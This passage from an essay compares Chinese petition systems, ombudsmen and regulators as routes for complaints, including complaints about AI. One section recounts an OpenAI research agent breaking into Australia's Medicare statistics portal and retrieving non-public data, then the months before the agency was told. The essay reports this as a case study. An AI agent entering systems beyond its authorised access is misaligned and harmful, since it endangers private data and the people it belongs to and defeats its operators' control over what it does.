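Even if every receiver were fully independent, petitions and AI complaints would still differ in some ways, including whom they accuse. Most petitions are directed at officials or judges, while most AI complaints concern companies. Zhang Taisu estimates that in the early 2000s at least 40% to 50% of petitions concerned administrative grievances and about another 40% sought to overturn court decisions. A state that upholds a petition pays for the remedy and may have to punish one of its own officials, whereas a regulator can make a company pay instead. The regulator may still hesitate if its government is counting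 on the company for growth, as Chinese environment bureaus hesitated to act against factories.

The other difference is what the complainant knows. The villager saw the road go through her woodland, but a rejected jobseeker may have no idea that software read her application. Few people would think to test for this as one iTutorGroup applicant did. The company's software turned away older applicants, and she discovered the problem when she applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview.

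Even a government can be in the jobseeker's position. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
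|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |

Staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of a public inbox. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email arrived.

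Part of this delay was the government's fault. But for 83 days Services Australia did not know it had anything to complain about, even though its security centre works around the clock. An independent regulator would have known no more. A xinfang petitioner usually knows what happened and the leadership needs to hear it from her, whereas here OpenAI knew and the injured party had to wait for OpenAI to tell it.

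Outside pressure then worked quite quickly. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long. On 28 September the company apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Eight days later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The emails came out in November because Fatima Payman, a senator from outside the government, asked for them.

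Chinese leaders don't have to answer to a senator like this one, and the Party controls the newspapers that might have obtained the emails. But parliament and the press mainly got Australians an explanation and an apology. If the agent had taken patients' records, the patients would still have needed a court or a regulator to get any redress.

### When independence matters less

The best argument against giving independence so much weight comes from ombudsmen. Most of them can only make recommendations, but public bodies often follow them, so a complaint body apparently does not need the power to give orders. The European Ombudsman reported that the EU institutions she investigates had accepted 90% of her proposals for 2014 and 77% for 2018.

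These figures make ombudsmen look somewhat more effective than they are. They cover only the cases in which the ombudsman proposed something, and many proposals are for better procedures rather than redress for one person. An ombudsman who avoids hopeless recommendations will also have a better record.

Expensive recommendations are harder to enforce. In March 2024 Britain's parliamentary ombudsman found that the government had not properly told women about a rise in their pension age, and recommended paying those affected between £1,000 and £2,950 each. That December the government apologised for sending letters late but refused to pay, citing a cost of up to £10.5 billion. The city in Jilin refused the insurance refund largely because of the cost too.

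Independence does not make an agency helpful either. EU law requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence, but campaigners accuse some of them of leaving nearly all complaints unprocessed. The CFPB has been less independent than those authorities since 2020, when the Supreme Court let the president remove its director at will, yet people who complain to it usually get an answer and sometimes get relief.

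For a small, simple claim, a deadline and a receiver who checks the answer may therefore help more than independence. Figures from Chinese hotlines also suggest this, if they are even roughly right. But the cuts at the CFPB show that such help can easily be lost when the executive controls the agency.

Independence matters more when a remedy would be expensive or embarrassing for somebody powerful. Even then, an ombudsman without binding powers has an advantage over a xinfang office that makes the same recommendation, because the ombudsman can publish it. A minister who rejects it then has to defend the refusal in parliament and in the newspapers. A Chinese bureau has to explain its refusal in writing to the xinfang office, and the petitioner may never see the explanation.
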